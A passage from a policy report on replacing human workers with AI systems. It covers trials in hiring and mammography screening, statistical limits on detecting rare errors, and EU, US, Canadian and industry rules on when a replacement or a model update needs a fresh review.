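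The company replaced the interviewer successfully, but the recruiters' work around the interview also changed. They relied less on the interview and more on the language test when they had not conducted the interview themselves. They also took longer to decide. Among people hired remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days without it, which used up the time saved by faster scheduling.

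The study's design is strong, and the researchers registered it in advance. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended, which is a reason to want an independent replication. The larger uncertainty is whether the results would hold in wider use. The experiment covered one company, one country and one kind of entry-level job for three months, and Jabarian thinks current voice agents suit structured roles with many applicants. The experiment didn't test what would happen if most employers used the same agent and applicants faced the same errors at each one, or if applicants learned to rehearse for it. It also didn't test letting the AI make the hiring decision, which employers would be tempted to do once the recruiters' review had become the slowest step.

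### Replacing the second radiologist

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of this work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard or AI-supported screening (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

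In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software therefore replaced the second reader for about nine women in ten, but a person still looked at every image. The software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were told to examine the image themselves before turning the marks on. The software failed to process 342 mammograms, and the programme used standard reading for those women.

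| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. However, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the detection of low-grade tumours still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

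A better test is how many cancers the screening missed. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years of the last appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers diagnosed in its group, compared with 73.8% for standard screening by two radiologists.

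MASAI removed a human check, as Robodebt did, but the researchers kept a radiologist on every case, measured how removing the check affected patients, and compared the result with the old process. The number of women screened also stayed the same, because the programme invites the same women at the same intervals however cheap it becomes to read their mammograms.

The trial used one version of one product, one maker's mammography machines and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' screening experience. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* warns that the benefits depend on the tool and on how a clinic fits it into its work. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a larger German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with similar recall rates. That study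 did not assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gain.

No trial of this length can show how well radiologists will read mammograms after a career of using the software, or whether they will grow careless about low scores. A health service might also use the time it saves to screen younger women. Cancer is rarer among them, so a larger share of the recalls would be false alarms even if the software worked equally well.

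### How much worse is acceptable?

Researchers can use a non-inferiority test to show that a replacement is safe. They decide in advance how much worse the replacement could be and still be acceptable, which they call the margin. The replacement passes only if the results make it implausible that it is worse by more than the margin. An ordinary statistical test, which asks whether two processes differ, is a poor way to show safety because small trials often have too little data to find a significant difference.

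MASAI's margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening could pass only if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of standard screening. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.2, so AI-supported screening passed.

Standard screening left about 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women. The results are compatible with anything from about 114 to 208 under AI-supported screening. The best estimate is an improvement, but the trial did not rule out 32 more missed cancers per 100,000 women, and its margin allowed up to 35. The researchers had calculated that they needed 100,000 women to get even this much precision.

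Setting the margin requires a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, which statistics cannot supply. A 20% margin may be reasonable when the new process also finds more cancers early and frees scarce radiologists. An agency that used the same margin for wrongful accusations of fraud would be accepting up to one extra false accusation for every five it already makes. It should have to state and defend that choice before it sees the results.

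### Errors too rare for a trial to find

Most agencies test a system on far fewer than 100,000 cases. Suppose an agency tries its new system on 300 benefit claims and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the trial cannot rule out an error rate of about 1%. At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 notices a week, that rate would mean 200 serious errors a week.

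A convenient approximation is that after *n* cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*:

| Trial cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors a week at 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

Volume matters even if accuracy does not change. Staff who handle 20,000 files a year and make a serious mistake in 1% of them will make 200 mistakes a year. A system with the same error rate that handles 20,000 files a week will make more than 10,000 a year, and the appeals office may still have only enough staff for 200.

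The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. If only 15 of the 300 claims came from people without a fixed address, a perfect result on those 15 would still be compatible with an error rate of 18% for that group. The agency can include extra cases from this group in the trial, as long as it reports them separately. The calculation also assumes that the trial cases are a random sample of real ones and that errors occur independently, but a system that misreads one form design could make hundreds of identical errors in a day.

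An agency can often run the system alongside staff for several months without acting on its answers, as *The Last Human Gate* proposes for early testing. This adds to the staff's work, so it will not show whether the system saves labour, but it provides thousands of cases in which a wrong answer harms nobody. After launch, the agency can keep checking a random sample each week. It will find rare errors gradually and must accept that some will affect people first.

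### People make mistakes too

None of this means a system must be perfect. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that critics judge software against an ideal, when the real alternative is officials who forget things, get tired and have prejudices. Officials working in groups also have faults such as groupthink. Coglianese and Lai call these human processes algorithms too, and consider them at least as hard to inspect as digital ones. They think an agency should ask which process works better.

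*The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (Conversable Economist, 2025), a summary of work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, distinguishes two human failings that software can avoid. Bias pushes decisions in a particular direction, as when a doctor gives too much weight to a similar case they saw recently. Noise makes decisions inconsistent, so the same case might be decided differently before and after lunch.

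Both trials support the argument. Two trained radiologists read each mammogram and still missed about a quarter of the cancers that emerged within two years, though some may not have been visible at the time. In the interview experiment, the share of applicants who got an offer varied considerably between recruiters. Some of that variation reflects different locations and vacancies, but Jabarian and Henkel think part of the AI's advantage came from asking questions more consistently than many separate recruiters did.

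Delay is also a drawback of the existing process. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of the US tax authority, which estimated in early 2022 that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process. A system that made slightly more mistakes but paid refunds months earlier could leave most people better off.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. Their objection is fair to anyone who thinks human failings are enough to justify a replacement, but less fair to Coglianese and Lai, who want officials to proceed case by case, define the goal precisely, have relevant data and show that the system improves on what it replaces.

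That last requirement is demanding, and few of the agencies in the welfare and policing cases met it. An agency cannot show an improvement if it has never measured its own staff's performance. Amsterdam did measure it, but most agencies have not. The comparison must also cover the whole existing process. Comparing a program with a clerk's first reading of a file would be misleading if the clerk would normally have phoned the applicant before refusing anything.

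### Why an equal average is not enough

Suppose an agency makes the full comparison and finds that its staff and a new system both get 2% of 10,000 payments wrong. The errors could still differ in kind:

| Type of error | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| Payment arrives a week late | 190 | 120 |
| Payment stops by mistake | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The averages are equal, but eight times as many people lose their income with the system. If the columns were reversed, the system would be a great improvement, but the averages would still be equal.

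An employer could also switch screening methods, see the same pass rate and not realise that different people were getting through. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared two automated ways of screening CVs. In one, a model judged each application in a single step. In the other, an AI agent for the candidate exchanged information with an agent for the employer. Even when the two methods passed similar numbers of applications, they did not pass the same ones, and some choices changed when the researchers reran the same method. The CVs were artificial and nobody was hired, so the results do not show which method chose better.

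The interview experiment has a similar gap despite its good average result. The overall offer rate rose even though applicants refused to go on talking to a machine in about 5% of the AI interviews and another 7% of the interviews broke down for technical reasons. If these applicants were a random selection, the loss was a modest drawback of a better process. If they were mostly older, hard of hearing or difficult for the speech software to understand, the new process shut out a particular group while improving the average. An employer could check who they were and offer each of them an interview with a recruiter.

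## When the law requires a fresh review

Suppose a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with an AI system, and the supplier later retrains the model. Either change could affect who gets a benefit, but the law may require a fresh review (a new legal, safety or impact assessment) after only one of them.

Product-safety laws regulate the product, so they deal better with the change in June. Laws on personal data and government decisions are better suited to the switch in January because they regulate what an organisation does to people. The EU's AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, but it also puts some duties on organisations that use AI.

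### How the EU AI Act classifies systems

Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits and several kinds of police work.

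Before selling a system for a listed use, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself.

The rules classify software by its use, and recruitment is on the list, so an employer cannot escape them by arguing that its software only does what its recruiters did before. But the conformity assessment covers the product and does not compare it with the process it replaces. A provider can therefore pass without learning that the employer's recruiters used to phone applicants whose CVs were unclear.

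The Act also covers only AI. To count as AI, a system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the Act's introductory text excludes software that only applies rules written by people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act. Robodebt's averaging rule would probably have fallen outside it, while a machine-learned system that raised the same debts would have been high-risk.

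Article 27 comes closest to requiring a review of the replacement itself. Before first using a system for most of the listed purposes, public bodies and some private companies must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They have to describe the process in which they will use the system, the people it will affect, the likely harms and the arrangements for human oversight. In similar cases they may rely on an earlier assessment, so an office that is too quick to call two cases similar could again assume that the replacement is like for like. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) recommends asking why the organisation prefers an AI system to an option without AI, first at the start and again at the end, when the organisation knows more about the risks and can judge whether the other option would achieve the same result more safely.

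### The exemptions for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights and does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
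- It looks for patterns or inconsistencies in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an applicant's documents.

The exemption for preparatory tasks is the easiest to apply too broadly. If software translating a medical certificate leaves out the word "not", the official who reads the translation may refuse a valid claim, even though translation seems like a minor task. The exemption should therefore depend on how much the output influences the decision and whether the official can check it against the original.

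A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it otherwise fits one of the four exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like someone's work performance, finances or behaviour. Rotterdam could not have avoided the rules by describing its fraud scores as preparation for an investigation.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database.

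### When the rules apply, and to which systems

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

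Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. If a supplier lawfully sold one unit before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose a supplier first sells a program for ranking CVs in mid-2027, and an employer buys it in 2029 to replace ten recruiters. The high-risk rules do not apply because the product is old, even though the replacement is new. Data protection and discrimination law still apply. The exemption is reasonable for an organisation that has used the same system in the same way for years, but it makes little sense for one that is replacing its staff for the first time. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply with the high-risk rules by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed.

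### Substantial modifications and new purposes

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system that has already passed one undergoes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider described and assessed in advance do not count, so a model can keep learning within planned limits.

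Responsibility can also pass to the customer. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if an employer buys a general writing assistant whose maker clearly rules out its use in recruitment, and a manager uses it to rank applicants, the employer has created a high-risk system even though the software is unchanged.

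The result would be different if the maker had promoted the assistant for almost any office task. Under the draft guidelines, the intended purpose of such a product includes high-risk uses, and the maker is responsible for them. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not remove that responsibility if the maker's examples or advertising encourage them.

### When is a changed system a new one?

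*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows how hard it is to apply the test for a substantial modification. In its main example, a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients. The supplier retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness by age, and adds explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the supplier insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

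Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it has the same function, comes with the same commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, and meets them to the same degree. The hospital's system would fail this test unless the supplier had planned the changes in advance. The test is better than overall accuracy, which can stay level while errors move from one group of patients to another. But it is probably too strict to decide when the law requires a fresh review, because an update that only improved the system would also make it a new one.

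The supplier in the example has sold licences to 12 healthcare institutions, so it also matters whether two copies count as the same system. If one hospital finds a dangerous fault, the others need to know whether it affects them too, and local changes may make this hard to tell. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for whether two stand-alone systems are the same. The 2026 amendments make this gap more serious, because the exemption for older products depends on whether a new copy is of the "same type and model".

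Changes too small to require a new assessment can still matter to the people who use the system. A caseworker may have learned that a system flags too many self-employed applicants, and keep ignoring those warnings after an update has fixed the fault. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that users need to know about such changes, but that telling them about every update would make the important ones easy to miss. They propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose and to whom.

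The line is especially hard to draw for AI agents, which can change their behaviour during use as they store memories and react to results. Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted. When they wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Draft guidelines published the following month address how to classify agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

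### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies to most of these replacements. Article 35(1) requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, "in particular using new technologies". This requirement covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI. European regulators have published nine criteria, such as scoring people, matching datasets, handling data about vulnerable people and using technology in innovative ways, and advise that a process meeting two of them will usually need an assessment. An automated check on benefit recipients could easily meet four.

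Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires a review, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. This is the closest European law comes to requiring a check on whether a task's risk profile is still the same. Suppose a city has used a program to check 1,000 selected benefit claims a year and decides to run it on all 30,000. The software and its purpose are unchanged, so the AI Act may not require a new conformity assessment. But many more people could now be falsely accused, so the city should review its GDPR assessment.

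An assessment can still be poor, as South Wales Police's was in *Bridges*. The organisation also decides for itself whether a high risk is likely, and a manager who sees the system as a copy of the old process may conclude that a high risk is unlikely.

### The American triggers

The United States has required federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new information systems since the E-Government Act of 2002. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), known as M-03-22, followed in 2003. It gives nine examples of changes that call for a new or updated assessment if they create new privacy risks:

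- converting paper records to electronic ones;
- making anonymous information identifiable;
- applying a new technology, or a new use, that significantly changes how a system handles personal information;
- merging or linking databases;
- adding passwords, biometrics or similar checks to a system that the public uses;
- regularly bringing in personal information from commercial sources;
- sharing functions between agencies in new ways;
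- altering a work process so that it leads to significant new uses or disclosures;
- adding information that raises the privacy risk, such as health or financial details.

The first example contradicts the like-for-like assumption, and it long predates the current wave of AI. A scanned file contains the same words as the paper one and may serve the same purpose, but anyone with access to the database can search a million scanned files in seconds. The eighth example is also relevant to replacements because it covers the work process as well as the technology.

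The list covers only privacy. A system that uses only data the agency already held might create no new privacy risk, even if it wrongly stops people's benefits. Agencies also don't need a new assessment for minor changes, and they decide for themselves which changes are minor.

A 2025 OMB memorandum, M-25-21, covers a wider range of harms. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. AI can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by naming a reviewer. The agency must test the system and assess its impact before using it. Afterwards, it must keep the assessment up to date and monitor the system, including for changes in the software, data or setting.

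*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classified 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. The agencies make these classifications themselves, and their chief AI officers can waive particular requirements in writing.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making explicitly covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers in federal administrative decisions. This includes technology that uses only fixed rules, so the directive would have covered a scheme like Robodebt.

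Before launching such a system, a Canadian department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels. One question is whether the system will replace human decisions that require judgement or discretion. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as expert review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The department must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change, but retraining a model may not change either, even if it changes who gets refused.

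Australia has not finished its planned legal framework for automated decisions. In a 2024 consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department discussed possible safeguards before, during and after an automated decision, including an assessment before launch. A separate government policy is phasing in impact assessments for some uses of AI, but it might miss another scheme based on fixed rules because it covers only AI.

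The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Software replaces people | Software in use changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assessment for AI with a listed use, unless an exemption applies | New assessment after a substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose |
| GDPR | Assessment if a high risk to people is likely | Review when the risk changes |
| US privacy guidance (2003) | Assessment of new systems that hold identifiable data about the public | Update if the change creates new privacy risks |
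| US memorandum on AI (2025) | Assessment if the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Monitoring and regular updates |
| Canadian directive | Assessment if software assists or replaces an official's judgement | Update when functions or scope change |

### Treating a new model as a new rule

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule or amendment and invite comments before adopting it. Arkansas lost the 2018 case about home-care hours because it had not met this requirement when it first adopted an algorithm. Caputo extends the idea to later updates. He argues that if retraining a model changes how an agency decides cases, the agency has in effect amended its rule, even though nobody has edited the text.

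Caputo would judge whether a model change is "material" by four factors:

- the effect on outcomes, such as the share of disability claims that the agency approves;
- the effect on reasons, such as a shift from work history to medical evidence;
- the effect on particular groups, whose results may get worse while overall accuracy improves;
- a change in the system's basic structure, as opposed to new training of the same kind of model.

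The second and third factors identify changes that a total would not show. Suppose a model approves 6,000 of 10,000 claims both before and after an update, but the new version approves 1,000 people whom the old one would have refused and refuses 1,000 whom the old one would have approved. The approval rate is the same, but 2,000 people have a different result. If the new version relies more on medical evidence, claimants also need to know to send more of it.

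After a material change, the agency would have to give notice, explain the expected effects and update its file on the system. Caputo wants this file to record tests, changes, and what human reviewers still do, including whether they use their discretion. The file would become part of the official record that courts examine, so people could challenge a decision by pointing to a missing or inadequate test. This is hard to do under a White House memorandum.

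One obstacle is *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), in which the Supreme Court stopped judges from requiring more public consultation than the statute does when agencies change their interpretation of a rule. Caputo replies that the proposal adds no new duty, because a material model change amends the rule itself. That is plausible when an update changes which facts count. But Caputo also says the process should be lighter than ordinary consultation on a rule, which fits poorly with the claim that the existing amendment process should apply. Congress could resolve this by enacting the lighter process.

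### Measuring whether a model has changed

An organisation cannot review a change it does not know about. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied whether outsiders can tell when developers change their large AI models. They used public documents and ordinary access to the services to score nine companies that offer their own models online, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

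| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered versions | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes measured safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents how customers can stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which version each general model name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's release notes show that "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten releases in 19 months. If a recruitment company had built a screening tool on that name and tested it only once, it would have ended up using a different model from the one it tested, even if it never changed its own software.

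The screening tool's supplier may also lack the information it needs for its own legal assessment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study done with a bank's software and compliance teams, found that companies building on another firm's model struggle to get the technical details that the AI Act requires them to document. Testing the model independently may not be an easy alternative, because six of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* have terms that forbid such testing or could discourage it.

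Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full new evaluation. A smaller measured drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component around the model, such as its standing instructions or safety filter, would require a log entry within a set time.

The rule that a change to a component can trigger a fresh review matters a great deal when an AI system replaces people. Suppose an agency changes its system's instructions from "ask for any missing payslip" to "refuse a claim with a missing payslip". The model is the same, but the agency has removed a check that a caseworker might have made.

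These triggers are more precise than words like "substantial", but someone has to choose the tests and thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer their own numbers only as illustrations. A company could also tune its model to give stable answers on the test prompts while its other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, keeping some secret, and legally protecting researchers who test models in good faith. Only one of them assigned the scores, though the other checked the evidence, and the scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what the companies do internally. Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain the central finding. One hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can confirm that it is getting the exact version it tested.

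### Asking whether the system replaces people

The third proposal is simpler. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) designed an assessment for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*. Early in a project, the developers answer questions about its context, including whether the AI system will replace a human, technical or mixed system that serves a critical function.

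The answers feed into a report on which risks the team should examine, how much to involve the people affected, and what to do next. This brings the replacement to the team's attention before anyone has decided that it is minor. The question also covers replacing one piece of software with another, which an agency may find even easier to regard as routine. But a "yes" doesn't show what the old process did, so the team still has to find that out from the staff.

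### Who decides that a change is minor?

Nearly all these rules let the organisation that wants to make the change decide first whether a review is needed. It knows the system best, and a regulator could not examine every update in advance. But it has a reason to find that no review is necessary, since a review costs money and may delay the launch. Robodebt's assurance to Cabinet, for example, came from the officials proposing the scheme.

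In the EU, authorities can correct a wrong decision later, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong. They can examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Failing to carry out an impact assessment required by the GDPR can cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

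The 2026 amendments made it harder for people outside the authorities to check a provider's claim that its system performs only a minor task. Providers that claim this exemption must still enter the system in the EU database and say which exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarize their reasons. The authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected applicant cannot see from the database why the provider thought its system was harmless. People affected by a high-risk system also have a right to an explanation of its role in a decision about them. If the provider has wrongly classified the system as minor, those people may be unable to use this right, even though an explanation could have exposed the mistake.

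Small changes can also add up without triggering a review. Suppose an agency reviews any update that raises its refusal rate by two percentage points or more. In a year it makes six updates that each raise the rate by 1.5 points, taking refusals from 10% to 19% of claims. None of the updates triggers a review, but the agency now refuses 9,000 more of every 100,000 claims. It can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version it reviewed instead of the version just before.

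If every change required outside approval, a supplier that found its system wrongly flagging disabled applicants could have to keep the faulty version in use during a long review. The prospect of that delay could also make the supplier reluctant to look for other faults. Urgent corrections need a faster process, with a review afterwards.

Caputo would divide the checking among auditors inside the agency, independent government auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central body that examines the systems with the greatest impact. Courts would presume that an agency's technical work was reasonable if it had passed a proper audit, though challengers could still point to specific flaws. This gives agencies a reason to invite scrutiny, but only if the auditors have the staff and skill to find problems. Auditors would also need to see the changes the agency decided not to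 review. If the agency logged every change and briefly explained why it considered any of them minor, auditors could check a sample.

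## Deciding whether a replacement needs fresh review

Nuclear plants, railways and medical device makers regularly replace parts, and each time someone has to decide whether the old approval still covers the new part. Their regulators provide short lists of questions for making this decision. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with a model faces a similar decision, but usually has no such list.

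### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

Every American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents its designers considered. A rule called 10 CFR 50.59 lets the plant's owner make many changes without asking the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The owner needs approval in advance if a change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence, or if it would have any of the eight effects listed in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*:

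- An accident in the report becomes more frequent.
- Safety equipment becomes more likely to malfunction.
- An accident in the report has worse consequences.
- A malfunction of safety equipment has worse consequences.
- A type of accident that is not in the report becomes possible.
- Safety equipment could malfunction with a result that is not in the report.
- The plant exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material.
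- The owner departs from the report's method of showing that the plant is safe.

For frequency, likelihood and consequences, only an increase that is more than minimal counts.

Under the rule, a new way of performing or controlling a safety function is a change even if the function stays the same, so an owner cannot skip the questions by saying that the new equipment does the same job. The rule also covers procedures, including the report's assumptions about what operators will do and how quickly.

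The owner answers the questions itself but must keep a written explanation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Guidance from the NRC (2018) describes the rule as "a threshold for regulatory review, not a determination of safety". A change can make a plant safer overall and still need approval, for example because it makes a new type of accident possible.

### Why digital controls were not like for like

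Many plants have replaced ageing analogue instruments with digital ones. The new instruments measure the same pressures and temperatures, and can also test themselves. Plants use several channels that do the same job, so that one broken instrument does not disable the safety system.

Unlike analogue parts, which tend to wear out at different times, software does not wear out. The NRC's inspection guide *Digital Retrofits Not Receiving Prior Approval* (1998) explains that any software fault is present from installation and identical in every channel that uses the same software.

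Suppose a plant has three analogue channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion uses. The plant replaces them with three digital channels that share one software fault, which disables all of them once in 10,000 uses. All three now fail together 100,000 times as often, even though each channel fails only a tenth as often.

In 1992 the NRC's staff proposed requiring approval for essentially all digital replacements of safety-related equipment. After discussions and public comments, the NRC (1995) told owners that they could make many simple replacements without approval, but would probably need it for major systems such as the one that shuts down the reactor.

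The 1995 letter also explained that engineers' doubt about whether the new equipment is safer triggers a review, but doubt only about how much safer it is does not. The NRC later relaxed the underlying rule, and EPRI's *Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (2002) updated the industry's advice to match.

According to *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), nobody can yet estimate with confidence how often shared software faults will disable a safety system. Engineers therefore assume such a failure happens and work out the consequences. Under the policy in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), the depth of this analysis depends on the risk. If the failure could be serious and nothing else adequately prevents or limits it, the plant must have a backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. An operator acting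 by hand can be that backup if there is enough time.

A caseworker can provide a similar backup if she reaches her own view from a claimant's documents instead of the model's summary.

### Six criteria for a railway

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies to technical and operational changes on railways, and to organisational changes that could affect operations or maintenance. If a change affects safety, and no national rule settles whether it is significant, the railway decides using six criteria:

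| Criterion | What the railway considers |
|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | The worst credible result, allowing for other safeguards |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or to this organisation |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is |
| Monitoring | Whether staff can keep watching the changed system and step in |
| Reversibility | Whether the railway can return to the old system |
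| Accumulation | Recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant one at a time |

If the change is significant, the railway must carry out a full risk assessment and have an independent body check it. Otherwise it only has to record its reasons.

Several of the criteria would suit a benefits office well. A model that 50 other cities use is still new to the next city that buys it. The accumulation criterion would cover a series of small updates that would each go unreviewed on their own. But the regulation sets no thresholds, so two railways could reach different conclusions about the same change.

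### Medical software and changes agreed in advance

Many medical devices reach the American market after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use.

Under FDA guidance from 2017, a change to a medical device's software usually needs no new clearance if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the software to its cleared specification. The maker does need new clearance if the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm that existing safeguards do not control, or if it could significantly affect how well the device performs its medical function.

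Repeating this process every time a maker retrains a model would be slow. Since the end of 2022, American law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, their risks, how the maker will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

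For example, a company could plan to retrain its software on images from another brand of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours. This plan is stricter than a general promise to monitor the software, because the company has to choose the pass mark before it knows the result.

### Where the comparison weakens

People notice a derailment and agree that it is harmful, but they disagree about whether investigating an honest benefit claimant is a harm or an acceptable consequence of trying to catch fraud. Many harms also go unnoticed, since a job applicant may never learn that software misjudged her. An agency therefore cannot conclude from a low number of complaints that a system makes few mistakes.

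The nuclear questions also depend on the safety analysis report. Few welfare offices, police forces or employers have a comparable record of what could go wrong under the old process and how often it did. Without one, they cannot tell whether an increase is more than minimal.

None of these tests directly measures how many more people a replacement will affect. This omission matters less for a reactor, because new controls do not increase the number of reactors, but a model can examine ten times as many claims as the caseworkers did. The nuclear and railway tests also do not check whether errors shift from one group of people to another, which is often the main dispute in welfare, policing and hiring.

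### A bank laboratory's five gates

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a test designed for replacing people. They work at the AI laboratory of Santander, a Spanish bank, though the test is not the bank's official policy. A job passes through five "gates" in order:

| Gate | Condition for passing | Result if the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15% | Keep the human role |
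| Unwritten knowledge | Risk score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Resilience | Risk score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Regulation | Risk score below 0.70 | AI does the work under human supervision |
| Trust | Risk score below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |

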